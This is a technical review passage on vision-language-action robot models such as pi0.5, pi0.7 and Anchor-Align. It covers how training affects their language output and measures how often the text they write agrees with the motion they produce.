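Lin and colleagues tested how well a robot followed language instructions on a real table with six to eight objects. They ran 45 trials each for familiar objects, rephrased instructions and unfamiliar objects. Training on web-style questions, descriptions of robot or human movements, or data from other robots improved the results, but none of these sources significantly changed performance on tasks from the training data. With all of them, the robot averaged 69.4% on the language-following tasks, counting partial progress, and succeeded at 72.6% of new tasks in simulation.

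The effect on the text was very different. Lin and colleagues took the backbones out of the trained models and tested them on standard questions about images. On one of these tests, GQA, the scores out of 100 were:

| Training data | GQA score |
|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 before robot training | 31.68 |
| Robot actions only | 0.06 |
| Plus web-style questions | 57.69 |
| Plus scripted descriptions of robot movements | 0.00 |
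| Plus GPT-5's descriptions of robot movements | 0.06 |
| Plus GPT-5's descriptions of human videos | 0.02 |
| Plus other robots | 0.01 |
| All of these sources combined | 58.02 |

After training on robot actions alone, the model could no longer produce language, a result that *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) also reports for π0. Every added data source made the robot better at following instructions, but only the web-style questions kept the backbone able to answer questions. Data that improves how the motion responds to language may therefore do nothing to preserve the text output, and vice versa.

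A model that scores near zero on GQA may still be able to describe its own movement, because it was trained on sentences like "Left gripper moves forward" and GQA requires a different kind. Lin and colleagues did not report how well the models described movements when given robot images, which would be better evidence of whether text and motion agree.

In a two-phase version of the training, web-style questions improved the robot's performance in both phases, but descriptions of robot movements helped only in the first. Lin and colleagues suggest that the descriptions help the model connect language to action early on, but add nothing new later because they cover the same recordings. A developer who cares only about motion could therefore drop them from the second phase. The text output would then have no training targets on robot images for the last 200,000 steps, while training on those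 same images kept changing the motion. π0.5 avoids this by keeping subtask labels in its second stage.

FAST tokens did not help in this study, and they made the robot worse at new tasks. This seems to contradict the knowledge-insulation results, where the tokens were essential. One likely reason is that Lin and colleagues let the motion error train the backbone, so the backbone did not depend on the tokens to learn about movement. The amount of data may matter too. FAST tokens worked significantly better when they covered other robots as well as the target robot, and Lin and colleagues expect the tokens might help with much larger datasets.

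### Answering questions by moving a cube

A text test can show that a backbone still knows something, but not that the robot can act on that knowledge. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) test directly whether it can. Their protocol, Act2Answer, converts a question about images into a short simulated task. Two pictures lie on a table, and the robot has to put a cube on the one the instruction describes, such as the picture of a particular celebrity or emotion.

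The movement is the same for every question and needs no difficult grasp, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from poor motor skill. The suite has 1,720 questions in 12 categories. The robot answers each one twice, with the pictures swapped the second time, so a robot that always goes left scores exactly 50%. A cube that lands near neither picture counts as wrong, so a score can fall well below 50% even if the robot has no preference for wrong answers.

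The table shows part of the results, and its average weights the 12 categories equally. Models in the first three rows were also trained on images with text, while those in the last three were trained mainly or only on robot data.

| Model | Colour | Emotion | Celebrity | Average of 12 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magma | 89% | 72% | 94% | 72% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | 91% | 63% | 68% | 62% |
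| InternVLA-M1 | 90% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| SpatialVLA | 87% | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | 89% | 48% | 50% | 53% |
| π0 | 86% | 51% | 38% | 50% |

All six models can choose by colour, which shows that they can interpret the task and carry it out. Most do little better than chance in the categories that need more knowledge, and none reliably beats chance at counting.

Kachaev and colleagues link training on images and text to better scores, but the averages only partly support this. Most of the difference between the two groups comes from Magma, and InternVLA-M1 does no better than SpatialVLA, which had almost no such training. Unlike the experiments by Lin and colleagues, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training mixture, because the models also differ in backbone, size and robot data.

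Kachaev and colleagues also tested the original vision-language models on a text version of the task, showing each model the first camera image and asking whether it could see a named picture and, if so, where. Prismatic, the model behind OpenVLA, got 99% right for celebrities and 82% for emotions, while OpenVLA was at chance on both when it had to move the cube. In most categories, the gap between a robot model and its original was roughly 20 to 40 percentage points.

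The comparison does not work for π0. PaliGemma, the model π0 was built from, scored about 50% in every category, including 47% for colour, where π0 scored 86% by moving the cube. PaliGemma presumably can tell colours apart but fails to answer in the required form. Results from Lin and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. On MMBench, another test of image questions, the basic version of PaliGemma 2 scores 0.01 out of 1, and a version further tuned to follow instructions scores 0.68. A text score can therefore understate or overstate the knowledge that the motion uses.

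To find out where the knowledge goes, Kachaev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the correct side of the table from each layer's activations. They did this for four categories: attributes, states, emotions and counting. In π0, the best backbone layer allowed 65% accuracy and the best layer of the action expert 55%. Since guessing gives 50%, the expert kept only about a third of the usable signal:

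(55.4 − 50) / (65.0 − 50) = 0.36

Magma kept about 87% on the same measure. π0's expert can read every layer of the backbone, including the one with the strongest signal, but it made little use of that layer. Its training did little to encourage this, because robot demonstrations seldom require telling a happy face from a sad one.

The signal was usually strongest in the backbone's middle layers and weaker near the top, where a language head would read it. A language head added to such a model could therefore also fail to produce the answer. Kachaev and colleagues did not have the robot models answer in words, so their results compare a robot's choices with text from its original model.

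## When the model's written subtask is fed to the action module

Training with matching labels connects a model's text and motion only indirectly. π0.5 also connects them directly when the robot runs. The model writes the next subtask, and the action expert uses those words as input when it generates motion. No other design with a separate action module ties text and motion more closely, but the words are only one of several inputs that shape the movement.

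### What the motion depends on

Black and colleagues write π0.5's output as a product of two probabilities:

p(motion, subtask | observation, command) = p(motion | observation, subtask) × p(subtask | observation, command)

Under the chain rule of probability, the motion term would be p(motion | observation, subtask, command). Black and colleagues leave out the overall command, assuming that it adds nothing useful once the action expert has the subtask and the observation.

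The subtask is a bottleneck because the action module doesn't receive the original command. Suppose someone asks the robot to clear the table but leave the cup on the right, and the model writes "pick up a cup". The action module isn't told which cup to leave, so it may take the one on the right. The text and the motion would then agree, but the robot would have disobeyed the command. The bottleneck also helps keep the text and motion in agreement, because the command cannot steer the arm toward a cup that the subtask doesn't name.

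The formula still holds even if the subtask has no effect on the expert's output. In that case, the two outputs agree no more often than if they were drawn separately. How much the subtask affects the action depends on what the expert learned in training.

π0.7 drops the assumption. In the example prompt that Ai and colleagues give, the overall task is "peel vegetables" and the subtask is "pick up the peeler", and the model receives both. The arm can therefore respond to the command even when the subtask leaves something out, but it can also follow the command where the two differ.

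### Changing who writes the subtask

Black and colleagues tested how much the written subtask helps by changing where it came from. The robot did the same four household tasks as in the tests that removed data sources. It earned points for partial progress, such as one for each dish it picked up and one for each dish it put in the sink.

| Source of the subtask | Subtask labels in training | Result |
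|---|---|---|
| π0.5 itself | Yes | Best |
| None, so the motion part receives the overall command | Yes | Second |
| A human expert | Yes | Below both of the above |
| None | No | Significantly worse than the full model |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Worst |

Every version trained with subtask labels used the same action module, so GPT-4's poor result is good evidence that the written subtask affects the robot's motion.

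The second row supports the opposite conclusion, because the action module could evidently often infer the next step from the images and the overall command. In those cases, a written subtask such as "pick up the left cup" may match the movement because both outputs depend on the same scene, rather than because the words directed the arm.

Black and colleagues included the human expert as an upper bound, but π0.5 did better with its own subtasks than with the expert's. In comparing π0.5 with GPT-4, they suggest that the model learns to choose subtasks that help its action module succeed. A person may choose a sensible step but describe it in words that the action module handles less well. π0.5's advantage over GPT-4 was clear when putting items in a drawer, but who or what chose the steps mattered less in the laundry task.

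None of these scores measures whether the robot's motion matches its text. If the text names the left cup and the arm clears the right one first, the robot still earns full points for clearing both. A robot can also lose points while its text and motion match. Black and colleagues report that the part of π0.5 that writes subtasks is easily distracted and sometimes has the robot open and close a drawer several times while it puts things away.

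### Text from one moment, motion from another

π0.5 uses each subtask it writes for several action chunks. Suppose the subtask is "pick up the left cup" and the gripper closes on the cup before the model writes the next subtask. The action expert now receives an old sentence and a new image, which shows the cup in the gripper. It may go on to carry the cup to the sink, as the demonstrators did. The robot's motion is then correct, but its text describes the previous step. If the expert followed the sentence strictly, it might try to grasp the cup it already held. Relying on the images can therefore make the robot more useful while lowering the agreement between its text and motion.

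π0.7 has more parts that can get out of step. A person or the separate high-level policy supplies its subtasks, and a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will look later, generates its subgoal images. Ai and colleagues built the world model from BAGEL, an image generation and editing model with 14 billion parameters. It receives the current camera images and the subtask. Its training targets were the last frames of labeled segments, so for "pick up the left cup" it should produce an image of that cup in the gripper.

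A subgoal image can specify details that the written subtask leaves out, such as how to grip a handle. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 trained much faster with subgoal images, because it mostly had to infer which movement leads from one image to the next. They therefore included the images in only 25% of the examples in each batch. In 30% of those examples, they removed the subtask text, since the image often conveys the same information in more detail.

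share of all examples with a subgoal image and no subtask = 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%

In another 17.5%, the model receives both the subtask text and a subgoal image, and it can often predict the movement from the image alone. The remaining 75% have no subgoal image, so the text matters more there.

The subtask can therefore affect the motion directly as words or indirectly through the image. If the subtask names the left cup but the world model mistakenly shows the one on the right in the gripper, the action expert receives text and an image that conflict. Its training makes it likely to follow the image, and an operator who sees only the text would have no warning that the robot might pick up the wrong cup.

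The parts also run at different speeds. π0.7 takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to generate a chunk on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor, and is slowest when it uses both subgoal images and its memory of past frames. The world model takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s. So that the robot doesn't have to wait, separate threads produce the subtasks and the images, and π0.7 uses the latest of each. The program requests a new image when the subtask changes, or four seconds after the last image.

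Suppose the robot runs at 50 commands a second and uses 25 commands from each chunk, so it needs a new chunk every half second. At time 0, the subtask changes from the left cup to the right one. The model started on its latest chunk 0.05 seconds earlier, and each chunk takes about 0.13 seconds to compute.

| Time in seconds | Subtask text | Latest subgoal image | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | Left cup | Left cup in the gripper | π0.7 starts computing a chunk |
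| 0 | Right cup | Left cup in the gripper | The world model starts on a new image |
| 0.08 | Right cup | Left cup in the gripper | The arm starts a chunk that uses the old text and old image |
| 0.58 | Right cup | Left cup in the gripper | The arm starts a chunk that uses the new text and old image |
| 1.25 | Right cup | Right cup in the gripper | The new image is ready |
| 1.58 | Right cup | Right cup in the gripper | The arm starts a chunk that uses the new text and new image |

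The arm follows the old subtask for the first 0.58 seconds. For the next second, it follows chunks computed from text that specifies one cup and an image that specifies another. The text, the image and the movement all correspond to the same step only after 1.58 seconds.

Images also age when the subtask stays the same. If the four seconds count from the moment an image is finished, the robot may be using an image based on a scene 6.5 seconds old by the time its replacement arrives:

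1.25 (to generate it) + 4 (until the next request) + 1.25 (to generate the next one) = 6.5 seconds

If someone moves the left cup during that time, the text "pick up the left cup" is still correct, but the image shows the gripper in the wrong place. Ai and colleagues prepare the model for some of this by training it with real images from varying distances into the future and with images from the world model, so it practices with imperfect goals. The model also receives new camera images for every chunk and can use them to correct its aim.

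### When the images already predict the movement

Up-to-date text still has no effect if the action expert has learned to ignore it. Training encourages the expert to use the text only where the text adds information that the images lack. Suppose the demonstrators took the nearer cup in 98 of 100 recordings, and the labels always name the cup they took. The uncertainty about the cup that remains for someone who has only the image is:

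H(cup | image) = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

If demonstrators took the nearer of two cups in 98% of the recordings, the written subtask can contribute at most about 0.14 bits, on average, to predicting which cup they chose. If they had taken each cup half the time, the maximum would be 1 bit, about seven times as much. An action expert that always reaches for the nearer cup is wrong in only 2% of the recordings, so using the text would improve its predictions only slightly. At run time, it will reach for the nearer cup even when the subtask names the farther one.

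*LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary robot data encourages shortcuts like this one. One instruction typically accompanies hundreds of camera frames, and image tokens in the model's input often outnumber text tokens by ten or a hundred to one.

To test for the problem, they trained a model with a 1-billion-parameter backbone and a flow-matching action head on short movements, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. They then kept the instruction and the robot's joint state the same and changed only the image. Each row of the table covers 100 cases.

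| Image | Movements in the instructed direction | Similarity to the demonstrated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded with this instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| None | 63% | 0.16 |
| From the same scene but not paired with the instruction | 66% | 0.37 |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

A movement counts as correct if it ends anywhere on the instructed side of its starting point, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The similarity score is 1 if the movement is in exactly the demonstrated direction and −1 if it is in the opposite direction.

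With the original images, the model appears to follow instructions almost perfectly. With images from the opposite movement, it goes the wrong way more often than not. The result without an image is harder to interpret, because the model had always received images in training and may have failed partly because the input was unfamiliar. The images did not fully determine the movement, because if they had, the last row should show about 2%, not 35%. Either the words or the joint state, which also came from the original recording, must have had some influence.

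The text in this test was an instruction from the researchers, not a subtask written by the model. But an action expert also receives the model's subtask as input text, so the same shortcut could make a robot ignore its own plan.

To address this, Lin, Du and colleagues pretrain the model without images. They cut recordings from DROID, a public robot dataset, into 33,116 short segments with descriptions of the movement, and trained the model to predict each movement from the description and the joint state. In tests without images, the model then moved in the instructed direction in 99% of cases, and in 95% when the joint state came from a movement in the opposite direction. These tests cannot show whether a conflicting image would still override the words.

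Their tests on a real robot are more convincing on that point. In three tasks, the robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or put a drink in one of nine grid cells. The starting scene was the same for every target, so only the instruction identified the right one. With 20 attempts per task, average success was:

| Pretraining before the robot learned these tasks | Average success |
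|---|---|
| None | 38.3% |
| Segments with images | 48.3% |
| Segments without images | 81.7% |
| Both kinds mixed | 83.3% |

So practice in connecting words to movements helped much more when the robot could not get the answer from the images. Some of the gain may come from better motor skill, since the robot had to complete the task as well as choose the right target.

### Changing the words and watching the arm

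The most direct test of the tie between subtask and motion would keep the scene and the command the same, change "left" to "right" in the subtask the model has just written, and count how often the arm switches cups. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) ran a related test on the instruction. They changed LIBERO instructions so that the robot could not validly carry them out, for example by naming an object that was not in the scene, and recorded how often it completed the original task anyway.

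| Model | Valid instruction | Contradictory instruction | Missing object | False spatial relation | Physically impossible request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 93.1% | 74.5% | 66.0% | 40.1% | 49.4% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 93.8% | 76.8% | 79.4% | 59.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 78.8% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 50.0% |

The first column is an average over all the matched tests. The results for missing objects fit the activation patching experiments, in which naming an absent object had little effect inside π0.5's and GR00T N1.7's action modules. The contradictory instructions are weaker evidence of a shortcut, because part of such an instruction can still match the original task.

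Even when the altered instruction stopped a robot from finishing the task, its arm often started toward the original object. For tasks that a model completed with a valid instruction but not with the altered one, Hou and colleagues compared how much closer the gripper got to the original object in each run. On average, the approach with the altered instruction was 59% of the approach with the valid one for π0.5, 68% for GR00T N1.7 and 69% for π0. A prompt telling the models to check the instruction first, and not to act if it was invalid, made no consistent difference across the eight models in the study.

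If a language head wrote a subtask naming a missing cup, an arm that behaves this way might carry on with the familiar task. The rates would probably be lower for robots in varied homes, because all the tested models were versions prepared for LIBERO, where the image often reveals the task.

π0.7 follows words better than its predecessors, including words that contradict its training data. Ai and colleagues tested this with two reversed tasks. In the training data for clearing tables, the robot puts trash in a trash bin and dishes in a separate bin for dirty tableware. In "Reverse Bussing", it has to put seven dishes and utensils in the trash and five pieces of trash in the other bin, for one point each. A robot that followed its usual habit would score 0 out of 12.

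In "Reverse Fridge to Microwave," the robot must move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although Ai and colleagues collected data only for the other direction. The task is worth six points, four of them for opening and closing the two doors, so a robot could earn several points without moving the plate the right way.

π0.7 did significantly better than the earlier models on both tasks. On the fridge task, however, subgoal images were critical to its success. The words alone were evidently not enough to overcome the habit, but the arm could follow them once the world model had converted them into an image. The whole system followed the instruction, though much of the credit belongs to the image and not to the direct path from words to motion.

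Another experiment gives better evidence for the direct path. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task they had collected no demonstrations for. Given only that request, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step commands. The model's weights were the same both times, so the more detailed instructions must have changed what the arm did. Earlier models generally couldn't follow such coaching.

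Ai and colleagues then used the coaching commands to fine-tune the high-level policy, which wrote the steps itself. Across five unfamiliar tasks, the robot did about as well with these written subtasks as with a live coach. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

### Correct plans followed by the wrong movement

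The robot's motion can also fail to match the text when the text is correct and up to date. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 to alternate between writing plans and generating motion. Each plan lists all the steps, the steps already completed and the next one. Google's general-purpose model Gemini drafted the training plans from videos of LIBERO demonstrations, and the researchers checked them.

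π0.5's subtasks can go out of date between updates, but this model decides for itself when to stop moving and revise its plan. The text should therefore change when a step ends. Google describes Gemini Robotics 1.5, a robot model from 2025, in similar terms, as alternating actions with reasoning in natural language. Google has published much less than Physical Intelligence about how its model generates motion, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly the written reasoning controls the movement.

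The mismatch remained even with better timing. On tasks from the training data, all the plans that Wu and colleagues examined were correct, and most failures happened because the action module did not carry them out. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese. Such errors were more common with unfamiliar instructions, objects or camera angles.

Their remedy takes advantage of the random noise that starts each movement. After the model writes a plan, the program:

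1. Generates ten candidate movements for the next step.
2. Runs each one in a simulator until the model is ready to update its plan.
3. Shows GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, the plan, an image from the start of the task and the predicted final image.
4. Has the robot carry out the first candidate that GPT-4o judges to have completed the step.

The robot model's weights stay the same, so any improvement comes from choosing among movements it could already produce. On familiar tasks, checking raised success by 8%, to between 94% and 97%. On new combinations of familiar tasks, the gain was up to 15%. For example, a model trained to put A and B in a basket, and separately to put C in it, had to put A and C in. These tasks began from the same scenes as the training demonstrations, so the images matched a task the robot already knew and only the words were different.

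Writing a plan already helped a lot on the new combinations. As the training data grew, success stayed at around 15% for ordinary π0 but rose substantially for the version that wrote plans. Written plans also made the robot less sensitive to rephrased instructions, which lowered ordinary π0's performance by 12%. The model could convert an unfamiliar request into steps that the action module had practised. However, more varied training data had a drawback. Wu and colleagues suggest that it also made the movements more varied, and so more likely to depart from a correct plan.

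If bad luck in the random draw caused all the mismatches, ten candidates should have nearly eliminated them. Suppose each candidate has an independent 30% chance of carrying out the plan and the checker makes no mistakes. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

A task with three such steps would then succeed about 92% of the time. When Wu and colleagues changed the background and the camera angle, their method succeeded only 45% of the time, although this was more than 17% better than any alternative they tested. Many failures must therefore have affected all ten candidates at once, as a shortcut would, or the checker must have missed them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot help if the model proposes no good movement, and that GPT-4o sometimes misjudges fine contact between the gripper and an object, or scenes where one thing hides another.

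The gains also don't measure how often the robot pursued the wrong goal. The checker compares the plan with the outcome, so it rejects a candidate that reaches for the soup and drops it, as well as one that takes the cream cheese. Only the second candidate attempts a different next behaviour from the one in the text.

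## What measurements of text-motion agreement show

Tests of robot models usually score only the motion. Dalal and colleagues, who ran the test with the green and pink mugs, also compared the motion with text. They asked each model's language head which way the arm should move next and counted how often the answer matched the direction of the model's action output. In three models trained with existing methods, the two matched about as often as random guesses would. In a fourth, which learned both outputs from the same robot images, they matched 78.4% of the time.

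### One question with six answers

The test uses simulated runs in LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that rewords instructions, replaces objects or swaps their positions. For each camera frame, the program:

1. Takes the change in the hand's position from the action output and keeps only the largest component, which gives one of six directions: left, right, up, down, forward or backward.
2. Drops the frame if the hand barely moves or if its direction changes within the next five frames.
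3. Gives the language head the same observation and asks in which immediate direction the hand should move to do the task, with the six directions as options.
4. Treats the answer as a direction in the camera's view, converts it to the robot's coordinates and compares it with the movement.

A match counts even if both outputs are wrong, so the test measures text-motion agreement and not accuracy.

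| Model | What produces the motion | Agreement | Task success | Correlation of agreement with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Separate regression head | 16.8% | 61.0% | −0.03 |
| Co-training with knowledge insulation | Separate regression head | 14.3% | 48.5% | +0.10 |
| MolmoAct | Language head | 13.2% | 53.5% | −0.18 |
| Anchor-Align | Separate regression head | 78.4% | 71.9% | +0.51 |

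VLA-Adapter attaches a small action module to a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and fine-tunes both on task demonstrations. The knowledge-insulation and Anchor-Align models have the same design but are trained differently. MolmoAct, from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 7 billion parameters.

Uniform guessing among six directions would match 16.7% of the time, however the arm moves. A language head that always gives the same answer could score higher or lower. If the arm moves down in 40% of frames and backward in 5%, always answering "down" would score 40% and always answering "backward" would score 5%. We would therefore expect scores of 13% to 17% from text that carries no information about the motion, and the small differences between the first three models probably mean little.

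Separate random draws of text and motion cannot explain VLA-Adapter's low score, because its regression head uses no noise.

The correlations relate agreement in each run to whether that run succeeded. Anchor-Align's correlation of +0.51 means that agreement accounts for about a quarter of the variation in success (0.51² = 0.26). In the other models, agreement is close to chance and differs between runs mostly by luck, so it could hardly predict success. Dalal and colleagues point out that the correlation doesn't show that agreement causes success. An unfamiliar layout, for example, could lower both agreement and success.

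### Training both outputs on the same image

Anchor-Align adds two terms to the usual error in the motion:

loss = motion error + 0.05 × anchoring error + 0.02 × alignment error

The anchoring error keeps the backbone's activations close to those of the original pretrained model. A frozen copy of that model processes the same images and instruction, and the loss penalizes the squared difference between the two sets of activations in all 24 layers. Unlike knowledge insulation, this method lets the motion error train the backbone.

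The alignment error trains the model to describe its movement in words. A program averages the demonstrated movement over a chunk and picks the largest component, much as in the test. If the hand moves mostly left and slightly forward, the label is "left". The model predicts this label from the activations at the last slot of the instruction, just before it generates the motion. A small trainable layer connects these activations to the original language head, which stays frozen.

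At run time the model doesn't need to produce the word, and the action module never receives it, so the agreement comes entirely from training. In π0.5, by contrast, the action expert receives the subtask that the model has written.

Dalal and colleagues tested each addition separately, then tested the full method with two sets of wrong labels. In the shuffled set, a forward movement was always labelled "right", a leftward one "forward", and so on. In the unrelated set, the labels were words such as "purple" and "music". The table gives average success on LIBERO-PRO and on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as camera angle, lighting and image noise.

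| Training | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Alignment only | 65.9% | 88.6% |
| Anchoring only | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Both | 71.9% | 90.3% |
| Both, with shuffled direction words | 61.4% | 84.9% |
| Both, with unrelated words | 63.3% | 85.7% |

Both controls required the model to distinguish the same six directions, so the benefit must depend on the meaning of the words. The controls also included anchoring, which alone reaches 68.1% on LIBERO-PRO. Wrong words therefore cancelled most of the gain from anchoring, and correct words added only 3.8 points to the score from anchoring alone.

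The shuffled model is also an example of competent motion with bad text. It completed as many tasks as the ordinary model, but its language head, if it learned its labels, would name the wrong direction for almost every movement.

On real robots, Dalal and colleagues measured success but not whether text and motion agreed. They ran 20 trials per condition. When asked for the pink mug, Anchor-Align picked it up in every trial but put it on the plate in only 40%. The ordinary model usually took the green mug. Both models in this test had a flow-matching action module of the type used in GR00T. In a cluttered scene, Anchor-Align raised success from 45% to 70% with that module and from 40% to 85% with a regression head. In failed trials on one robot arm, Anchor-Align approached the wrong object once, compared with ten times for ordinary fine-tuning, but dropped objects about as often (13 times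 against 12).

### Information that the language head does not express

A model's text can fail to match its motion because the shared activations lack the relevant information, or because the language head doesn't turn that information into the right word. To find out which, Dalal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the direction of movement from the backbone's final activations, just before the action tokens. They trained the classifiers on one group of LIBERO tasks and tested them on both that group and another.

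| Backbone | Same group of tasks | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, never trained on robot data | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.0% | 21.4% |
| Anchoring only | 70.7% | 28.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 94.4% | 30.3% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, a classifier could read the direction from the activations 86% of the time, while the model's answers matched its motion only 16.8% of the time. The two figures come from different conditions, since the agreement test changes the scenes and the wording, but the gap suggests that the backbone encoded the direction and the language head did not express it. In the table scene, the shared activations could encode that the arm should go left in a form that the action module can use but that no longer leads the language head to produce the word "left".

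Ordinary fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to answer questions. *Training VLAs with Vision-Language Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, a March 2026 draft by Dalal, Patel and colleagues, reports accuracy on GQA, the test that Lin and colleagues used. The model scored 36.4% before fine-tuning, 13.5% after 2,500 steps and 2.3% after 10,000, a 94% loss. Anchoring alone kept the score at 35.3%. The full method kept about 65% of the original accuracy, so learning the direction words may have reduced the model's general ability to answer questions.

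VLA-Adapter's 16.8% is weak evidence that the model's text describes one plan while its motion follows another. A model that can barely answer any question about an image will also fail a question about its own movement, so VLA-Adapter may not produce usable text at all. Either problem would be equally bad for an operator, but the two would need different fixes.

### Models without a separate action module

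MolmoAct has the lowest agreement of the four models, 13.2%, even though it produces text and motion with the same language head. If separate modules were the main cause of disagreement, models with a shared head should do better. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) represents movements as tokens, much as RT-2 does. Before the action tokens, the language head generates 100 tokens that encode the depth of the scene, then up to five points that trace the hand's planned path across the image. The motion depends on all of these.

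Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Magma*, use 256 ordinary vocabulary tokens for robot actions and no separate action module. They found considerable conflicts between tasks even though all the outputs had the same format.

*ChatVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a less clear case. It uses the same attention layers for answering questions and controlling the robot, but different feed-forward weights for each. The prompt determines which weights are active, so a question about the cups and a reach for one of them pass through partly different networks.

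In the draft, Dalal and colleagues report how often each model's text and motion matched the correct direction, as well as how often they matched each other. These accuracies make it possible to estimate the agreement between two unrelated outputs. If the text is right with probability a, the motion is right with probability b, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other five directions:

P(agreement) = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / 5

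| Model | Text correct | Motion correct | Agreement | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatVLA | 20.3% | 20.4% | 20.9% | 16.8% |
| MolmoAct | 22.6% | 48.3% | 15.5% | 18.9% |
| Magma | 27.3% | 28.0% | 17.2% | 18.1% |

In all three models, text and motion agree about as often as unrelated outputs would. Kachaev and colleagues had robots answer questions by moving a cube, and Magma did best. So a model's knowledge can guide its choice of movement even when the model can't describe that movement in words.

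Unrelated text and motion outputs can agree less often than either is correct, a pattern the draft treats as a sign of misalignment. MolmoAct's text is right only 22.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so poor text alone is enough to explain most of its mismatches.

The draft's result on grasping questions is harder to dismiss. Magma's text was correct 49.4% of the time and its motion 49.5%, but the two agreed in only 10.8% of cases. If the question has two possible answers, unrelated outputs should agree about half the time. The figures would fit if, for example, the text almost always described the gripper as closed while the action tokens almost always kept it open. Each would then be right about half the time, and they would rarely match.

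These results show that text and motion can disagree even without a separate action module, but they don't rule out a benefit from generating both in one stream. In the agreement test, the answer and the movement come from separate runs with different prompts, so neither can affect the other. In the RT-2 variant that writes a plan before its action tokens, the motion can depend on the plan.

A model doesn't need a separate action module to lose the ability to produce text, either. Zhou and colleagues gave OpenVLA, which also produces motion with its language head, 13 tests of image understanding, and it scored zero on every one for which they report a result. In their own experiments with a model that generates motion by diffusion, training only on robot data had the same effect. Adding template-like reasoning text to the robot data restored some of the lost ability. They conclude that the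 model had kept part of its knowledge and that robot training had disrupted the connection between that knowledge and language.

### How far disjoint supervision explains the results

Anchor-Align has a separate action module and still reaches 78.4% agreement, so separation doesn't rule out high agreement. It differs from VLA-Adapter mainly in its training, which suggests that disjoint supervision explains the low scores better than the architecture does, although this explanation needs some refinement.

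Two of the low-scoring models learned to produce two kinds of output from the same robot images. MolmoAct learned to predict a path and a movement, and the knowledge-insulation model learned to predict FAST tokens and continuous motion. But neither learned to describe those movements in words. Learning two kinds of output from the same images apparently does not help with a third, so the training has to include sentences about the motion for a model's text to match it.

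The experiments leave open whether those sentences must come from the same images as the motion. The shuffled and unrelated words test only whether meaning matters. A control could train the direction words on one half of the demonstrations and the motion on the other half. If agreement stayed high, the important factor would be learning to name directions in robot images, whether or not the motion was trained on the same images.

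Anchor-Align also had an advantage in the test because its training, unlike that of the other models, used the same six words and nearly the same rule for assigning them. Its score shows that developers can train a model's text and motion to agree on this question, but not that the model would name the cup it is about to pick up or report that it has dropped one. Dalal and colleagues don't report agreement for anchoring or alignment alone, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

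The conversion between coordinates could also lower the other models' scores. If the camera faces the robot, the left side of the image is the robot's right. Suppose the arm moves to the robot's left and the language head outputs "left" from the robot's point of view. The program treats this as the camera's left, converts it to the robot's right and records a mismatch, even though the description was correct. The other models face this risk because only Anchor-Align learned a fixed convention for the six words during training.

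Using one word per movement adds some error too. If the hand moves 3.1 millimetres forward and 3.0 millimetres left, the program labels the movement "forward". The answer "left" is almost as good, but it counts as a mismatch.

The scenes also offer little real choice. The main LIBERO-PRO results use variations of LIBERO's Spatial tasks, where each scene goes with a single task. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions completed 90.2% of the original Spatial tasks, compared with 97.8% for one trained with them. When several tasks shared a scene, the model trained without instructions succeeded only 9.8% of the time. Anchor-Align's word and movement might likewise match less often if two cups were equally good to pick up.

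The size of the models also limits the comparison. Three of the four agreement figures come from a backbone with 0.5 billion parameters. Dalal and colleagues found that Anchor-Align also raised success on reworded instructions from 73.6% to 89.0% with a 3-billion-parameter backbone, but they did not measure agreement at that size.

### Knowledge insulation and LAP in the same tests

According to the appendix of the current paper, Dalal and colleagues trained the knowledge insulation model with the discrete action loss that Driess and colleagues consider essential. Without that loss, the 14.3% for knowledge insulation would be uninformative. The backbone learned to predict FAST tokens from robot images and to answer questions about web images, with three robot examples for every web example.

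The March draft describes only the stop-gradient and the web questions. The model in that draft completed 12.2% of the tasks with reworded instructions, compared with 53.6% in the current version. The added loss may account for much of the increase, which would fit the claim that it is essential. But VLA-Adapter's score on the same test also rose, from 74.2% to 91.1%, without any such change to its training. Something else must have changed between the versions, so the FAST tokens cannot explain the whole increase.

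| Training method | Reworded instruction | Replaced objects | Swapped positions | LIBERO-Plus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.1% | 89.6% | 2.3% | 85.1% |
| Knowledge insulation | 53.6% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 72.4% |
| LAP | 93.2% | 95.0% | 12.4% | 81.8% |
| Anchor-Align | 97.0% | 96.2% | 22.6% | 90.3% |

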